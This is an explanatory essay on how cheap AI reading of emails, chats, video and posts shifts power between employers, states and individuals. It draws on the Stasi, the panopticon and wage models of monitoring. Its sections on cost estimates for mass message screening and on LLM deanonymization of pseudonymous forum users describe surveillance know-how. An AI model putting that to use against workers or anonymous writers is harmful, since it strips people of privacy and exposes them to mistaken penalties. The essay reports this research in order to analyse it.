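# How cheap AI monitoring shifts power between employers, states and individuals

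## Why watching people was expensive, and why that limited power

Monitoring means collecting information about what people do, judging it, and being able to act on the judgment. Employers and governments have long been able to record far more than anyone could read. If a company has 200 office staff whose contracts let it read anything they send on its systems, and each of them sends 50 messages a day, then at fifteen seconds per message it would take about 42 hours to read one day's messages. That is work for about five full-time readers, and the messages are almost certainly not worth five salaries, so nobody looks unless something has already gone wrong. With software that goes through all 10,000 messages overnight, the company could routinely use the access its contracts already gave it.

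Some white-collar employers already run AI over staff email and messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, to assess office culture, according to Wilneida Negrón and Aiha Nguyen in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. AI does this reading for a small fraction of what human readers cost. That might shift power between people, because the cost of human readers used to limit how much anyone could monitor.

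### Principals, agents and power

Economists call the manager in this example a principal and the employee an agent. The agent does what the principal wants done, and knows more about how it was done. A homeowner who pays for a new roof has the same problem with the roofer, because the homeowner can't see under the tiles from the ground. The homeowner can climb up and look, pay a surveyor to look, or hold back part of the money until after the first winter, but each option takes time, effort or money. Rulers and citizens fit this description less well, since a citizen has usually not agreed to do anything for the ruler. The gap in knowledge is much the same, though, because the ruler would like to know what people say at home and can't easily find out.

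Power here means the ability to change what others do through rewards or penalties they cannot easily escape. Ease of escape matters as much as the penalties. A cook bullied by a head chef can find another job within days in a town with a dozen restaurants, but has to put up with much more if there is only one. What a person would have if they left is their outside option, and a good one weakens almost any threat an employer can make.

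Worker rent is the part of a worker's pay above the minimum that would make the job worth taking. If a warehouse worker would accept 18 dollars an hour and the warehouse pays 22, the rent is 4 dollars. The worker would lose that rent along with the job, which gives the employer a hold over them. Some employers pay this extra amount for that reason. A wage high enough that the fear of losing it keeps people from shirking is called an efficiency wage, and it appeals most to employers who cannot watch the work directly.

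Nineteenth-century railway workers may have earned more partly because their employers could not easily monitor them. *Power and Progress* (2022), by the economists Acemoglu and Johnson, contrasts the railways with the early textile factories, which relied on close monitoring. According to the book, the railways chose higher wages instead, both for efficiency-wage reasons and because their staff were hard to monitor.

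This definition of power is narrower than some. The social theorist Steven Lukes (2012) describes a view on which the powerful need not do anything deliberate, because people censor themselves in anticipation of how the powerful would react, or come to see their own low place as natural and even beneficial. The narrower definition also covers self-censorship from fear of a penalty, but it excludes contentment with one's place, which is hard to connect to the price of reading messages.

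### Four steps, two of them slow

Monitoring takes four steps: collecting records, understanding them, deciding what to do about the person concerned, and enforcing the decision. In a shop, a camera over the till can collect the records, but somebody has to watch the footage closely enough to notice that the cashier scanned one item and bagged two. Somebody then has to decide whether that was theft, a slip or a favour to a friend, and whether it is worth a confrontation. Finally, the shop has to dock the cashier's pay, dismiss them or call the police, and make sure the decision holds.

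Machines took over much of the collecting long ago, but people still had to understand the material and make decisions about it, because both tasks require language and some sense of context. An hour of recorded conversation takes roughly an hour to listen to. So when recording became cheap, records accumulated faster than people could review them.

Because reading everything was too expensive, principals usually read a sample. Suppose a manager reads one message in fifty, chosen at random, and always recognises a forbidden one. The detection probability, q, is the chance of catching someone who breaks a rule. Here q is 2 percent for an employee who sends one forbidden message and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, for one who sends fifty. Sampling therefore detects habits fairly well but single acts poorly, even though a single act, such as leaking a document or calling a union organiser,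 is often what the principal most wants to know about.

A rough measure of deterrence is q times the penalty. If q is 2 percent, a 1,000-dollar fine deters a calculating employee about as much as a 20-dollar fine that is sure to be imposed. The principal can try to make up for a low q with a harsher penalty, but the harshest penalty an employer can impose is dismissal, which deters only people whose alternatives are worse than the job.

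### The panopticon

The best-known attempt to reduce the cost of watching people is the panopticon, a building that lets one inspector at the centre see everyone around the edge. Samuel Bentham wanted it for a workshop, and his older brother Jeremy always credited him with the idea, though people remember it as Jeremy's prison.

In the 1780s Samuel Bentham managed workshops for Prince Potemkin at Krichev, then in the Russian empire, where inexperienced local men made sailcloth, rope and ships' fittings under craftsmen he had recruited from Britain (Steadman, *Samuel Bentham's Panopticon*, 2012). By one historian's account, the craftsmen worried him as much as the labourers did, since they too lacked discipline, so he needed to watch the supervisors as well as the workers. His solution was a round building with an inspector's lodge in the middle. His brother Jeremy, visiting in 1786, wrote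 to a friend that the people inside would be constantly under the inspector's eye or, "what comes to nearly the same thing", would believe they were.

One inspector cannot watch everyone at once, but if nobody can tell when he is looking, each person has to behave as though he might be. That uncertainty reduces the number of inspectors needed. For the prison version, Jeremy Bentham proposed curtaining the central rooms and cutting peepholes the size of spangles in the curtains, so that the inspector could see out but the prisoners could not see in.

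War with the Ottoman Empire broke out in 1787, Potemkin sold the estate, and the Krichev workshop was never built. Samuel got another chance twenty years later with a School of Arts in St Petersburg, meant to train craftsmen and shipwrights. The building had a twelve-sided core, five radiating wings, and a central shaft about a metre wide that held a counterweighted chair. The inspector could raise or lower himself by pulling on ropes and arrive unannounced at any floor. It is hard to say whether the design worked. Samuel's wife wrote that other services took the best pupils fifty at a time, but Steadman notes that she was hardly unbiased and that nobody can say how much the architecture contributed to the school's success. The building burned down in 1818.

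Even in theory, the design saved labour only on watching. From the centre, an inspector could see whether hands were moving, but not whether a seam would hold, and he could not hear what two men were saying at the far end of a wing. The design also relied on people suspecting that they were being watched, and they would stop suspecting it without some real punishments from time to time. Anyone who wanted to know what people said and thought still had to employ other people to find out.

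### The Stasi

By the 1980s, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had become the world's largest secret police per head of population, according to Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi* (2014). The Bundesarchiv's *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz* (2026), teaching notes from the German federal archive, put its full-time staff at about 2,700 in 1950 and about 91,000 in October 1989. In a country of some 16 million, the 1989 figure meant roughly one staff member for every 180 inhabitants. Perhaps a third of the staff did no secret-police work, because an organisation of that size needs its own archivists, technicians and doctors.

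The ministry also used informants. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019), a study of the lasting damage to trust and incomes, describes them as ordinary citizens who kept their regular jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The ministry left only patchy statistics on them, so every total is partly an extrapolation. The Bundesarchiv gives a figure of about 180,000 in 1989. The German broadcaster DW, in *Citizen Spies* (2008), reported a historian's figure of 189,000, against an earlier estimate of 174,000. The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's records, also uses 189,000, or one informant for every 89 inhabitants. With full-time staff included, any of these figures means that about one person in sixty worked for the ministry.

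Mail inspection is an example of how the Stasi used this labour. The ministry received mail first and aimed to return it to the post office within twelve hours. One inspector checked the outside of 4,000 to 6,000 items a shift for anything odd, or one item every five to seven seconds over eight hours. Later checks picked out the addresses of people already under watch. Couriers took suspicious letters away for copying, and evaluators then searched the copies for suspect passages, getting through up to 800 letters a day. From the 1970s, the Stasi-Mediathek records, the ministry increasingly used machines to open and reseal letters. Officers in postal uniforms still decided which mail to filter out.

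Phone tapping was similar. In 1986 the Stasi listened in on almost 2.6 million calls and produced about 170,000 reports from them, or one for every fifteen calls. One report may cover several calls, so the share of calls that staff thought worth writing up may be higher. Staff recorded the conversations and typed them out word for word. Microphones in rooms took more preparation than phone taps, and the Stasi used them about a sixth as often. To search a home secretly, the Stasi had to keep every neighbour out of the building until the team had put everything back in its place. These searches were comparatively rare, which the Bundesarchiv attributes to the labour involved.

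Enforcement could also be slow. One method was *Zersetzung* (roughly "decomposition"), in which the ministry tried to wreck a person's reputation, career or friendships without an arrest. In one case, officers kept moving objects around in a young woman's flat until she withdrew from her normal life and sought medical care for what she took to be a breakdown. The method is now almost synonymous with the Stasi, but it took a great deal of staff time with no certain result, and the ministry used it relatively seldom. Penalties imposed through other institutions took less work. A university could bar a critical student from a final examination on the pretext of poor marks, and because the state ran the schools and universities, the student had few other places to apply.

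For East Germans, the outside option was to leave the country. Roughly 2.7 million people, around a fifth of the population, did so between 1949 and 1961. Lichter and colleagues report that emigration fell to about 0.1 percent a year after the Berlin Wall went up. The Wall made what the Stasi learned more useful because people could no longer easily escape the government's penalties, even though it gave the government no information about what they were saying.

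Informants had interests of their own, so the Stasi had to monitor them too, which added to the expense. An officer met each of his informants every few weeks to take their reports and assign new tasks, but he had no easy way of knowing what they had left out. Most of the files give political conviction as the informant's motive, though the ministry's internal studies found that a wish for personal advantage or fear of the consequences of refusing often lay behind it. The number of informants peaked at over 200,000 in the mid-1970s, and the Stasi then spent years weeding out those it considered ineffective.

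### Who gains when the cost falls

Cheap reading gives employers and rulers what the Stasi could never afford, but it also helps others who have been short of readers, provided they have the records and can act on what they find. A union could check every shift record at a company for unpaid overtime. A court could examine all of a firm's correspondence instead of only the part lawyers had time to read. A journalist with a leaked archive could do in a week what used to take a team a year.

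The parties differ in how well they meet those conditions. An employer usually holds the messages and can also dismiss the people who wrote them. Workers mostly have no access to their managers' messages, and if they did, they would still need a strike, a lawsuit or press coverage to act on what they read. Negrón and Nguyen mention a case at Amazon in which human-resources managers got into an employee email list where workers were discussing a union. It is hard to imagine workers getting into a managers' list in the same way. Unions that cannot stop the collection of data can still contest how it is used. The Teamsters, who represent delivery drivers, have fought to stop companies from firing drivers automatically on monitoring data alone.

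Records can also change hands, as the Stasi's did. In early 1990 Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who had defended dissidents for years, was leading a new party called Democratic Awakening into East Germany's first free election. Anonymous letters had accused him of being an informant, but few people wanted to believe them. Gieseke recounts that a citizens' committee in Rostock, working with the state prosecutor and archivists, then found thirty-one thick folders showing that Schnur had informed for the Stasi since 1964. He resigned within days, and his party won 0.9 percent of the vote. Meanwhile, former Stasi officers were leaking informants' names, some for money and others to draw attention away from themselves. By then the ministry had destroyed or removed perhaps a quarter of its files. Parliament decided to open the rest, and people who had been under surveillance could read which of their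 friends had informed on them and which had refused despite being suspected.

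## How AI lowers the cost of reading, watching and judging

AI has mostly cut the cost of understanding records and deciding what to do about them, which used to need people. For text, the input is whatever an organisation already stores, such as emails, chat messages, documents and call transcripts. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can read, summarise, classify and answer questions about documents. It can reduce the stored records to a yes or no, a score, a summary or a ranked list of people. A human writes the question and usually looks at the top of the list.

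### From keywords to open questions

Keyword search was the older way to get through text without reading it. A company worried about staff forming a union could search for "union". The search would return every mention of the European Union and the local credit union, but miss a message like "a few of us are meeting at Dana's on Thursday to talk about the contract".

Database matching fails in a different way, because it can only link records that share something, such as a name or a phone number. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, an article on the US law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of FALCON-SA, a tool made by the data-analysis company Palantir. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used it to link records across government and commercial databases. Analysts using earlier tools of this kind had to sort information into categories first, and they could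 do little with a rambling complaint that had no name or number attached.

An LLM can analyze reports, transcripts and posts in their original form, and its user can ask questions that a keyword search can't answer. One example from Just Security is asking who in a dataset is likely to take part in a protest against ICE. The LLM infers the answer from scattered remarks, and the answer may read just as smoothly when those remarks barely support it.

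Even cheaper tools can be used when the questions are fixed in advance. A "decision model" picks from a set list of options and attaches a probability to each. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gives the example of a customer who complains that payouts have failed for three days and the rent is due tomorrow. In one pass, the model picks which team should handle the complaint, whether it is urgent and how upset the customer is. A manager could use such a model to ask the same sort of questions about messages between colleagues. In November 2026, the firm put the cost of a million such tasks at between $14 and $859, depending on the model (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

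Records of behaviour, such as clicks, door-badge swipes, locations and purchases, are easier for ordinary software to process because they are already numbers, but interpreting them is hard. *AI May Bring Unprecedented Employee Surveillance*, a blog post by deadneurons, starts with the mouse wiggler, a device costing about fifteen dollars that moves a computer's cursor at random intervals so that idle-detection software registers its owner as busy. This works because the software measures movement and nobody examines the work. An LLM could compare the cursor activity with what the employee wrote in that hour. The post also imagines a system that scores client calls, notes hesitation in a morning meeting and recommends a "coaching conversation" to the manager. Someone could build this from existing parts, but the post doesn't describe any employer that has.

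### What a day's messages cost

If 1,000 people at a firm each write 5,000 words a day, they produce 5 million words a day. At 250 words a minute, reading all of it would take a person 333 hours and cost about $10,000 at $30 an hour. The same text is about 6.7 million tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read it for about $7, making human reading about 1,500 times as expensive.

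The cheapest models now cost far less than a dollar per million tokens. Muse Ember, a small model Meta released in November 2026, costs $0.10 per million for input and $0.50 for output, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). At that input price, the day's text costs 67 cents to read. The rates triple for requests above 200,000 tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026), but the firm can avoid this by sending each employee's text separately, at about 6,700 tokens each.

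Generating output can cost more than reading the text. Writing a 150-word summary for each employee adds ten cents in total. Giving a 30-token verdict on each message adds $1.50 if the day's text consists of 100,000 fifty-word messages. Many models also generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output. At 500 tokens a message, this reasoning adds $25.

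The table below compares Ember with two stronger models from OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. It takes their prices from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which are $2 for input and $10 for output for Sol, and $8 and $40 for Astra. Each cell gives the cost of one day, followed by how many times more the human readers cost.

| What the model produces | Muse Ember | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
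|---|---|---|---|
| One summary per employee | $0.77 (13,000×) | $15 (650×) | $61 (160×) |
| A short verdict on each message | $2.17 (4,600×) | $43 (230×) | $173 (58×) |
| 500 tokens of reasoning on each message | $26 (390×) | $513 (19×) | $2,053 (5×) |

The ratio therefore ranges from 5 to 13,000, depending on which model the firm buys and how much output it requests. These figures leave out the instructions sent with each request. If the firm sends messages one at a time with 300 tokens of instructions, the instructions add $3 a day on Ember, or 12 cents at the discounted rate for text the provider has already stored. The $10,000 likewise pays people only to read, and they would need more time to write anything down.

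A firm could save money by having Ember give a verdict on all 100,000 messages and sending only the most suspicious 1 percent to Astra, the strongest model, for the full 500 tokens of reasoning. This would cost about $23 a day.

Ember is considerably weaker than the OpenAI models, scoring 36 against Sol's 57 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's composite of difficult tests, but much monitoring doesn't require the kind of ability those tests measure. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Ember for extracting information and working through long documents, and quotes an executive at the software company Box who says the model can screen candidates against a detailed brief and flag the borderline ones. Judging whether an email is a complaint about pay is probably easier than screening candidates in this way.

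Buyers don't have to depend on Meta or OpenAI. Willison (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, at $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output. Anyone can download it, so an employer or a ministry with enough hardware can run it privately, where no supplier can see how it is used or cut off access.

The old method of reading one message in fifty had a 2 percent chance of catching any given forbidden message. If an AI model reads every message and recognises four out of five forbidden ones, that chance rises to 80 percent, at a cost of a couple of dollars a day.

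### Video

China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, according to *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney on Schneier on Security. The essay gives no source for the number, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. Some cameras may not record all day, but if all of them did, they would produce 14.4 billion hours of footage every day. Watching it at normal speed in eight-hour shifts would take 1.8 billion people, more than the population of China. If each person watched sixteen screens at once, it would still take about 112 million people. Even with a tenth as many cameras, it would take 11 million people watching sixteen screens each.

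Almost nobody would look at most of this footage unless software first picked out the parts worth watching. The simplest filters discard footage in which nothing moves. Others pick out people, vehicles or number plates, or compare faces with a list. An officer can then look at the resulting short clips or alerts, each with a time and place.

Face matching can also lead directly to a penalty. Schneier and Penney describe Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job, could not repay a series of loans and ended up on a blacklist. When he visited Beijing, the city's system recognised his face at a major intersection. It then displayed his picture, name and ID number on a nearby electronic billboard and labelled him untrustworthy.

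A face-matching system only checks whether a face is on a list. Newer general-purpose models can take footage and answer questions that nobody programmed in advance, such as whether anyone in the queue handed something to the driver. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon accepts video and speech as well as text, at $4 per million input tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Assuming one second of footage uses 100 tokens, an hour costs $1.44. That is about a twentieth of the cost of paying someone $30 an hour to watch one screen, though a person can watch several. At the same rate, all of China's footage would cost about $21 billion a day, so even a rich state would have to use cheap filters to discard nearly all of it before running a general model on the rest.

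Recorded meetings cost much less to analyse, because most of what matters in them is speech. The deadneurons post claims that analysing an hour of video calls now costs a fraction of a penny in computing. That seems right if the model gets only a transcript. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens, which Ember reads for about a tenth of a cent. Transcribing the call costs extra, as would analysing the speakers' faces.

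### Naming anonymous writers

Most people who post under a pseudonym are poorly hidden. Identifying one used to take a skilled person several hours, so it was rarely worth doing.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an LLM could identify people from what they had posted online. The study used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an LLM with web access a description of each person based on their posts. It named 226 of them (67 percent) correctly, named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

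A second test went in the other direction, starting with 987 people's LinkedIn profiles and searching for their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When the system was set so that 99 percent of its proposed matches were right, it found the accounts of 45 percent of the people. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent at the same standard.

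Adding more candidates made people only modestly harder to find. Under a looser standard, which required 90 percent of matches to be correct, the system found 68 percent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. The researchers extrapolate from this trend to about 45 percent among a million candidates, but they did not test a pool that large.

These rates probably overstate how often people who are trying to hide would be identified. Everyone in the two tests had at some point linked the account to a real name, and people who do that are unlikely to have been careful about what else they posted. Every profile in the second test also had a true match. A stalker or an investigator often can't know whether the person has an account on the site, and searching for an account that doesn't exist risks accusing a stranger.

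A more realistic test used interviews that the AI company Anthropic had held with 125 scientists and published with some identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues tested the model on interviews with 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. They judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and in the other 22 cases it refused or gave no answer. A researcher named Li had earlier identified six of 24. A quarter is a high share for transcripts already edited to protect the scientists, but nobody can fully confirm either result because the scientists' names are not public.

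Lermen and colleagues argue that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the change is in the price. Nico Dekens, an executive at the intelligence software company ShadowDragon, makes much the same point in MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026). The article lists one exception, identifying a writer's native language from their English, which would be hard for anyone but an expert.

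The same article reports studies in which LLMs inferred users' ages, sexes, incomes, locations and psychological traits from their posts. Just Security reports that LLMs have also inferred political ideology from text that did not state it. These guesses are harder to check than a name. A linked profile can show whether the model found the right person, but no equivalent record shows whether someone is anxious or disloyal, so the employer or official may never learn that a guess was wrong.

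### Confident errors

Models differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis runs, asks factual questions on many subjects and lets the model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. A model that always declines when it doesn't know scores zero.

In late October 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next release did worse, with 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Rates from before that month are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had just replaced or revised many of the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got more facts right than all but one other model, but it still guessed more than half the time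 when it lacked the answer.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still get many of its answers wrong. Muse Ember's rate is 17.4 percent, which Artificial Analysis describes as rarely hallucinating. But Ember declined 64 percent of the questions and got only 21 percent right, so about 40 percent of the answers it gave were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 percent of the questions right, and about 7 percent of the answers it gave were wrong.

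The test measures recall of facts, but a monitoring system is usually given the relevant text, so these numbers aren't error rates for reading emails. They matter more for questions the text can't answer. If a manager asks which of forty employees talked to a reporter and the messages don't show it, the right output is that there is no way to tell, but a model that guesses 59 percent of the time on hard trivia may well produce a name.

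Probabilities should help, since users can ignore flags that come with low confidence, but only if the confidence is accurate. Just Security cites a study of five LLMs that overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026), a guide to using these models for automated checking, reports that people often leave the cut-off at its default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. A cut-off that is tolerable for sorting customer complaints could be a poor one for deciding who gets a disciplinary interview.

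The wording of a question can also change a model's judgment. Artificial Analysis tests decision models on 120 questions in several versions, with the options reordered, the labels swapped or a yes-or-no question turned into its opposite. A reliable model gives equivalent answers to every version. Otherwise, it might answer yes both when asked whether an employee is loyal and when asked whether the employee is disloyal, and a manager who asked only one of those questions would not notice the contradiction.

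### Costs that have fallen less

The firm in the example already had its employees' messages, but a cheaper model would not give it access to what they said in the car park or wrote on their own phones. What a model can find depends heavily on how much material it has. In another of their tests, Lermen and colleagues tried to link the posts that 9,781 people had made in different film communities on Reddit, using only their opinions of films. When a person had mentioned just one film in both places, the system found the match 3 percent of the time, with 90 percent of its proposed matches correct. For people with ten or more films in common, it found 48 percent.

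Cheap AI models give anyone who uses them a reason to collect more data. Meeting recordings were hardly worth storing when nobody had time to play them back, but they are worth storing now that a model can review them. Governments can also buy some of the data they don't collect themselves. To get new kinds of records, however, an organisation still has to install cameras or software, buy data or get a legal order, and sometimes it has to persuade the people it wants to record to agree.

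Checking flags is still slow if a person does it properly. Suppose the model flags 1 percent of the firm's 100,000 daily messages, and someone spends five minutes on each to read the surrounding conversation. That takes 83 hours and costs $2,500 a day at the same $30 an hour, more than a thousand times the $2.17 that Ember's verdicts cost. The firm's total bill therefore falls from $10,000 to about a quarter of that. Flagging only one message in a thousand would cut the cost of checking to $250, but the model would miss more of the messages the firm was looking for. The number of false flags depends heavily on how rare those messages are.

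Organizations may be tempted to save money by not checking an AI system's output. Just Security points out that analysts may presume the output is correct, and may reasonably fear more blame for ignoring a correct flag than for acting on a false one. The harm then falls on the person flagged, who may face extra questioning at a border or be placed on a watchlist that is very hard to challenge.

Enforcement has become cheaper mainly where the penalty is a computer entry, such as a fine, a blocked account or a withheld bonus. Speed cameras have worked this way for years, and the billboard that shamed Lao Duan also needed no officer at the intersection. Schneier and Penney expect littering and jaywalking to be handled the same way, with immediate fines.

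Other penalties take about as much work as before. An employer who dismisses someone has to find and train a replacement, and may have to defend the decision in court. An arrest takes officers and a cell. The Stasi sent anonymous letters to wreck people's reputations, and its agents also entered people's flats and moved the furniture. An LLM could now write the letters, but a person would still have to enter the flat.

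## How better monitoring changes wages and effort

An employer can get people to work hard by paying an efficiency wage or by watching them closely. When watching gets cheaper, the employer has a reason to watch more and pay less. How far pay can fall depends on the workers' outside options.

In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2023) argues that AI, on its current path, could push wages down inefficiently. He uses a small model in which firms choose how closely to monitor workers, and it draws on two older models. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) showed how efficiency wages lead to unemployment. In *The labor market and corporate structure*, Acemoglu and Newman (2002) let firms choose their level of monitoring.

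### Two limits on the wage

The model needs six symbols, with all money in dollars per hour:

- w is the wage.
- e is the cost of effort, meaning the extra pay that would just make up for working hard instead of idling.
- m is the amount of monitoring the firm buys per worker, such as supervisors' time or software.
- s is the price of one unit of monitoring.
- q(m) is the detection probability that this much monitoring achieves. It rises with m, but by smaller and smaller steps.
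- u is the outside option, after subtracting any effort it takes.

Someone who works hard ends up with w − e. Someone who shirks saves the effort, but with probability q the firm notices and pays nothing, so a shirker gets (1 − q)w on average. The worker therefore works hard if w − e ≥ (1 − q)w. This simplifies to qw ≥ e, which means the pay a shirker can expect to lose must be at least as large as the effort saved. To make hard work worthwhile, the firm has to pay at least e/q(m).

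The worker also has to want the job, which requires w − e ≥ u, or a wage of at least e + u. The firm pays the higher of the two amounts.

Suppose e = 10 and u = 5. If the firm catches half of all shirkers (q = 0.5), it must pay $20 to deter shirking. The worker would have taken the job for $15, so $5 of the wage is rent. If better software raises q to two thirds, $15 is enough to deter shirking. That is also the least the worker would accept, so the rent is gone. At q = 0.8, $12.50 would deter shirking, but nobody would take the job at that wage, so the firm still pays $15 and gains nothing from the closer monitoring.

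Now suppose another large employer in town closes, and u falls to 2. The worker would now accept $12, and the firm can pay that little if it monitors closely enough to raise q to five sixths. Closer monitoring is profitable again, though the technology hasn't changed. Monitoring lowers pay by removing the worker's rent, but pay can't fall below the minimum set by the worker's outside option.

A minimum wage is another floor, and it removes the reason to monitor more closely. A firm that has to pay $20 anyway needs a q of only 0.5, so better software would be a waste of money. Acemoglu and Newman show that the same holds when a union pushes up pay. They suggest this is one reason the United States and Canada had more managers per worker than Italy, Spain, Japan or Norway between the 1970s and 1990s. The comparison is weak evidence, because countries define managers differently and corporate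 bureaucracies may have grown for other reasons.

### Why firms monitor too much

Suppose it costs the firm $3 an hour per worker to raise q from 1/2 to 2/3. The firm saves $5 an hour in wages, for a net gain of $2. The worker was already working hard for $20 and works just as hard for $15, so output stays the same and the worker is $5 worse off. Together, the firm and the worker lose the $3 spent on monitoring.

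The same thing happens at the margin, whatever the numbers. The firm chooses m to minimize the full cost of a worker, e/q(m) + sm, so it adds monitoring until the last dollar spent saves one dollar in wages. That dollar of wages simply moves from the worker to the firm, but the dollar of monitoring uses up real resources, such as the time of a supervisor who could have been producing. If the firm had spent one dollar less on monitoring, its total costs would hardly have changed and the worker would have been a dollar better off.

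Acemoglu and Newman describe monitoring as partly "rent-seeking", which means spending money to get a larger share rather than to produce more. In their model, unregulated firms always monitor more than would maximise total surplus, which is output minus the costs of effort and monitoring. But owners would lose some profit if firms monitored less, and no planner with the same limited information about effort as firms could help workers without hurting owners.

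Shapiro and Stiglitz also find that firms monitor too much, at least when output grows in proportion to the workforce, but for a different reason. Fear of unemployment also makes people work hard, and it requires no supervisors. Society would be better off with somewhat fewer jobs and less monitoring, so they propose taxing monitoring and returning the proceeds to firms.

A law or a union agreement may cap monitoring below what firms would choose. Relaxing the cap lets them cut wages, which makes each worker cheaper and leads them to hire more people. Each extra job adds w − e to total surplus, so relaxing the cap slightly lowers welfare if

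(w − e) × extra jobs < extra monitoring cost for the existing staff.

If employment can't change, the left side is zero and welfare always falls. Welfare also falls if the cap was already close to what firms wanted, because relaxing the cap then barely lowers their costs and creates hardly any jobs.

For a firm with 1,000 workers, monitoring at $3 per worker per hour costs $3,000 an hour. It lowers the full cost of a worker from $20 to $18 an hour. A new worker would produce about $19 an hour, which leaves $6 after subtracting the costs of effort and monitoring. The firm would therefore have to hire 500 more people to offset the $3,000 wasted on monitoring, and a 10 percent fall in labour costs is very unlikely to lead it to hire that many.

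The result is different with cheap AI. The firm in the earlier example spent about $2.50 per employee per day, or 31 cents an hour, to run AI over its staff's messages. If that were enough to raise q to two thirds, labour costs would fall by 23 percent, and about 42 new jobs per thousand workers would offset the cost of monitoring. Total surplus would probably rise.

The waste is therefore largest when monitoring is only just cheap enough to buy. At $6 an hour the firm doesn't buy it, and nobody loses anything. At $4.90 the firm buys it and spends nearly all of the $5 it saves in wages on monitoring. At 31 cents there is little waste, and the main objection to monitoring in this model is that most of the $5 goes from workers to owners.

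The calculation leaves out how unpleasant monitoring can be. If the worker would give up $2 an hour to avoid the software, the firm can cut the wage from $20 to $17 before the worker would rather leave. The firm gains $3 an hour and the worker loses $5, made up of $3 in wages and $2 in discomfort, so together they are $2 worse off even if the software is free. The firm doesn't have to compensate the worker for the discomfort as long as the worker has some rent to lose.

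Monitoring can also divert capital from production. *Worker Surveillance Capital, Labour Share and Productivity* (Askenazy 2020) models a firm that divides a fixed amount of capital between production equipment and equipment for watching workers. Once technology passes a certain threshold, the firm starts moving capital into surveillance. In the paper's numerical illustration, productivity growth then falls by about half, to 1.3 percent a year, and the workers' share of income falls from 60 to 54 percent in ten years. After 22 years, pay is so low relative to the strain that workers would refuse the job if the terms got any worse. After that, better technology lets the firm get the same effort with less surveillance equipment, and both productivity growth and the workers' share recover. The declines resemble those in the United States after the early 2000s, but many other explanations also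 fit the US figures. Software that costs cents an hour would also divert much less capital than the model assumes.

### When some workers are easier to watch

Technology has made some jobs much easier to monitor than others. Until the 1980s, a trucking company usually knew only roughly where its drivers were. Satellite systems then let it track each truck's location and even how the engine was running. Driving took the same skill as before, but drivers could no longer hide slack in their schedules, and the company could use the data to remove it.

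*Power-Biased Technological Change and the Rise in Earnings Inequality* (Guy and Skott, 2005) argues that information technology reduced the power of low-paid workers and may have increased that of some high-paid workers, whose decisions came to matter more. Power here means an employee's ability to affect the employer's results by working well or badly, which is narrower than power over other people. A technology is power-biased if it reduces this ability more for some groups of workers than for others.

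Most economists have instead explained rising wage inequality by skill-biased technological change, in which new technology raises the demand for some skills faster than people can acquire them. Guy and Skott use the electric typewriter with a correction ribbon as an example of a technology that changed only the value of skill. It made accurate typing less valuable but didn't let the boss see more of the typist's work. Many technologies affect both skill and monitoring. Bar-code scanners made a cashier's job easier and made it much harder to undercharge friends.

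Guy and Skott simulate an economy with two groups of workers that differ only in how closely a worker's risk of dismissal depends on effort. In this model effort can take any value, so closer monitoring makes people work harder. Both groups start with a wage of 4.45, in units where the unemployment benefit is 1. Effort starts at 0.45 and unemployment at 21 percent. The table shows what happens when firms become much better at monitoring one group, which becomes the low-paid one. The rows differ in the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one group's labour with the other's.

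| Elasticity of substitution | Low-paid wage | High-paid wage | Low-paid effort | Low-paid unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73 | 5.90 | 0.72 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 4.63 | 6.73 | 0.69 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 3.24 | 7.71 | 0.64 | 21% |
| 0.09 | 2.55 | 8.11 | 0.61 | 25% |

Extra effort from low-paid workers has the same effect as a larger supply of their labour. If firms can't use much more of that labour without also using more high-paid labour, its price falls. A warehouse with a limited number of trucks and planners, for example, gains little when its pickers work a third faster.

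*A model of power-biased technological change* (Skott and Guy, 2007) concludes that closer monitoring of low-skill workers may raise wage inequality, work intensity and low-skill unemployment. Inequality and effort rise in every row of the table, but unemployment rises only in the last row. Guy and Skott consider an elasticity of about 0.5 perhaps the most plausible. With that value, low-paid workers work much harder for about the same pay, while high-paid workers earn about 50% more.

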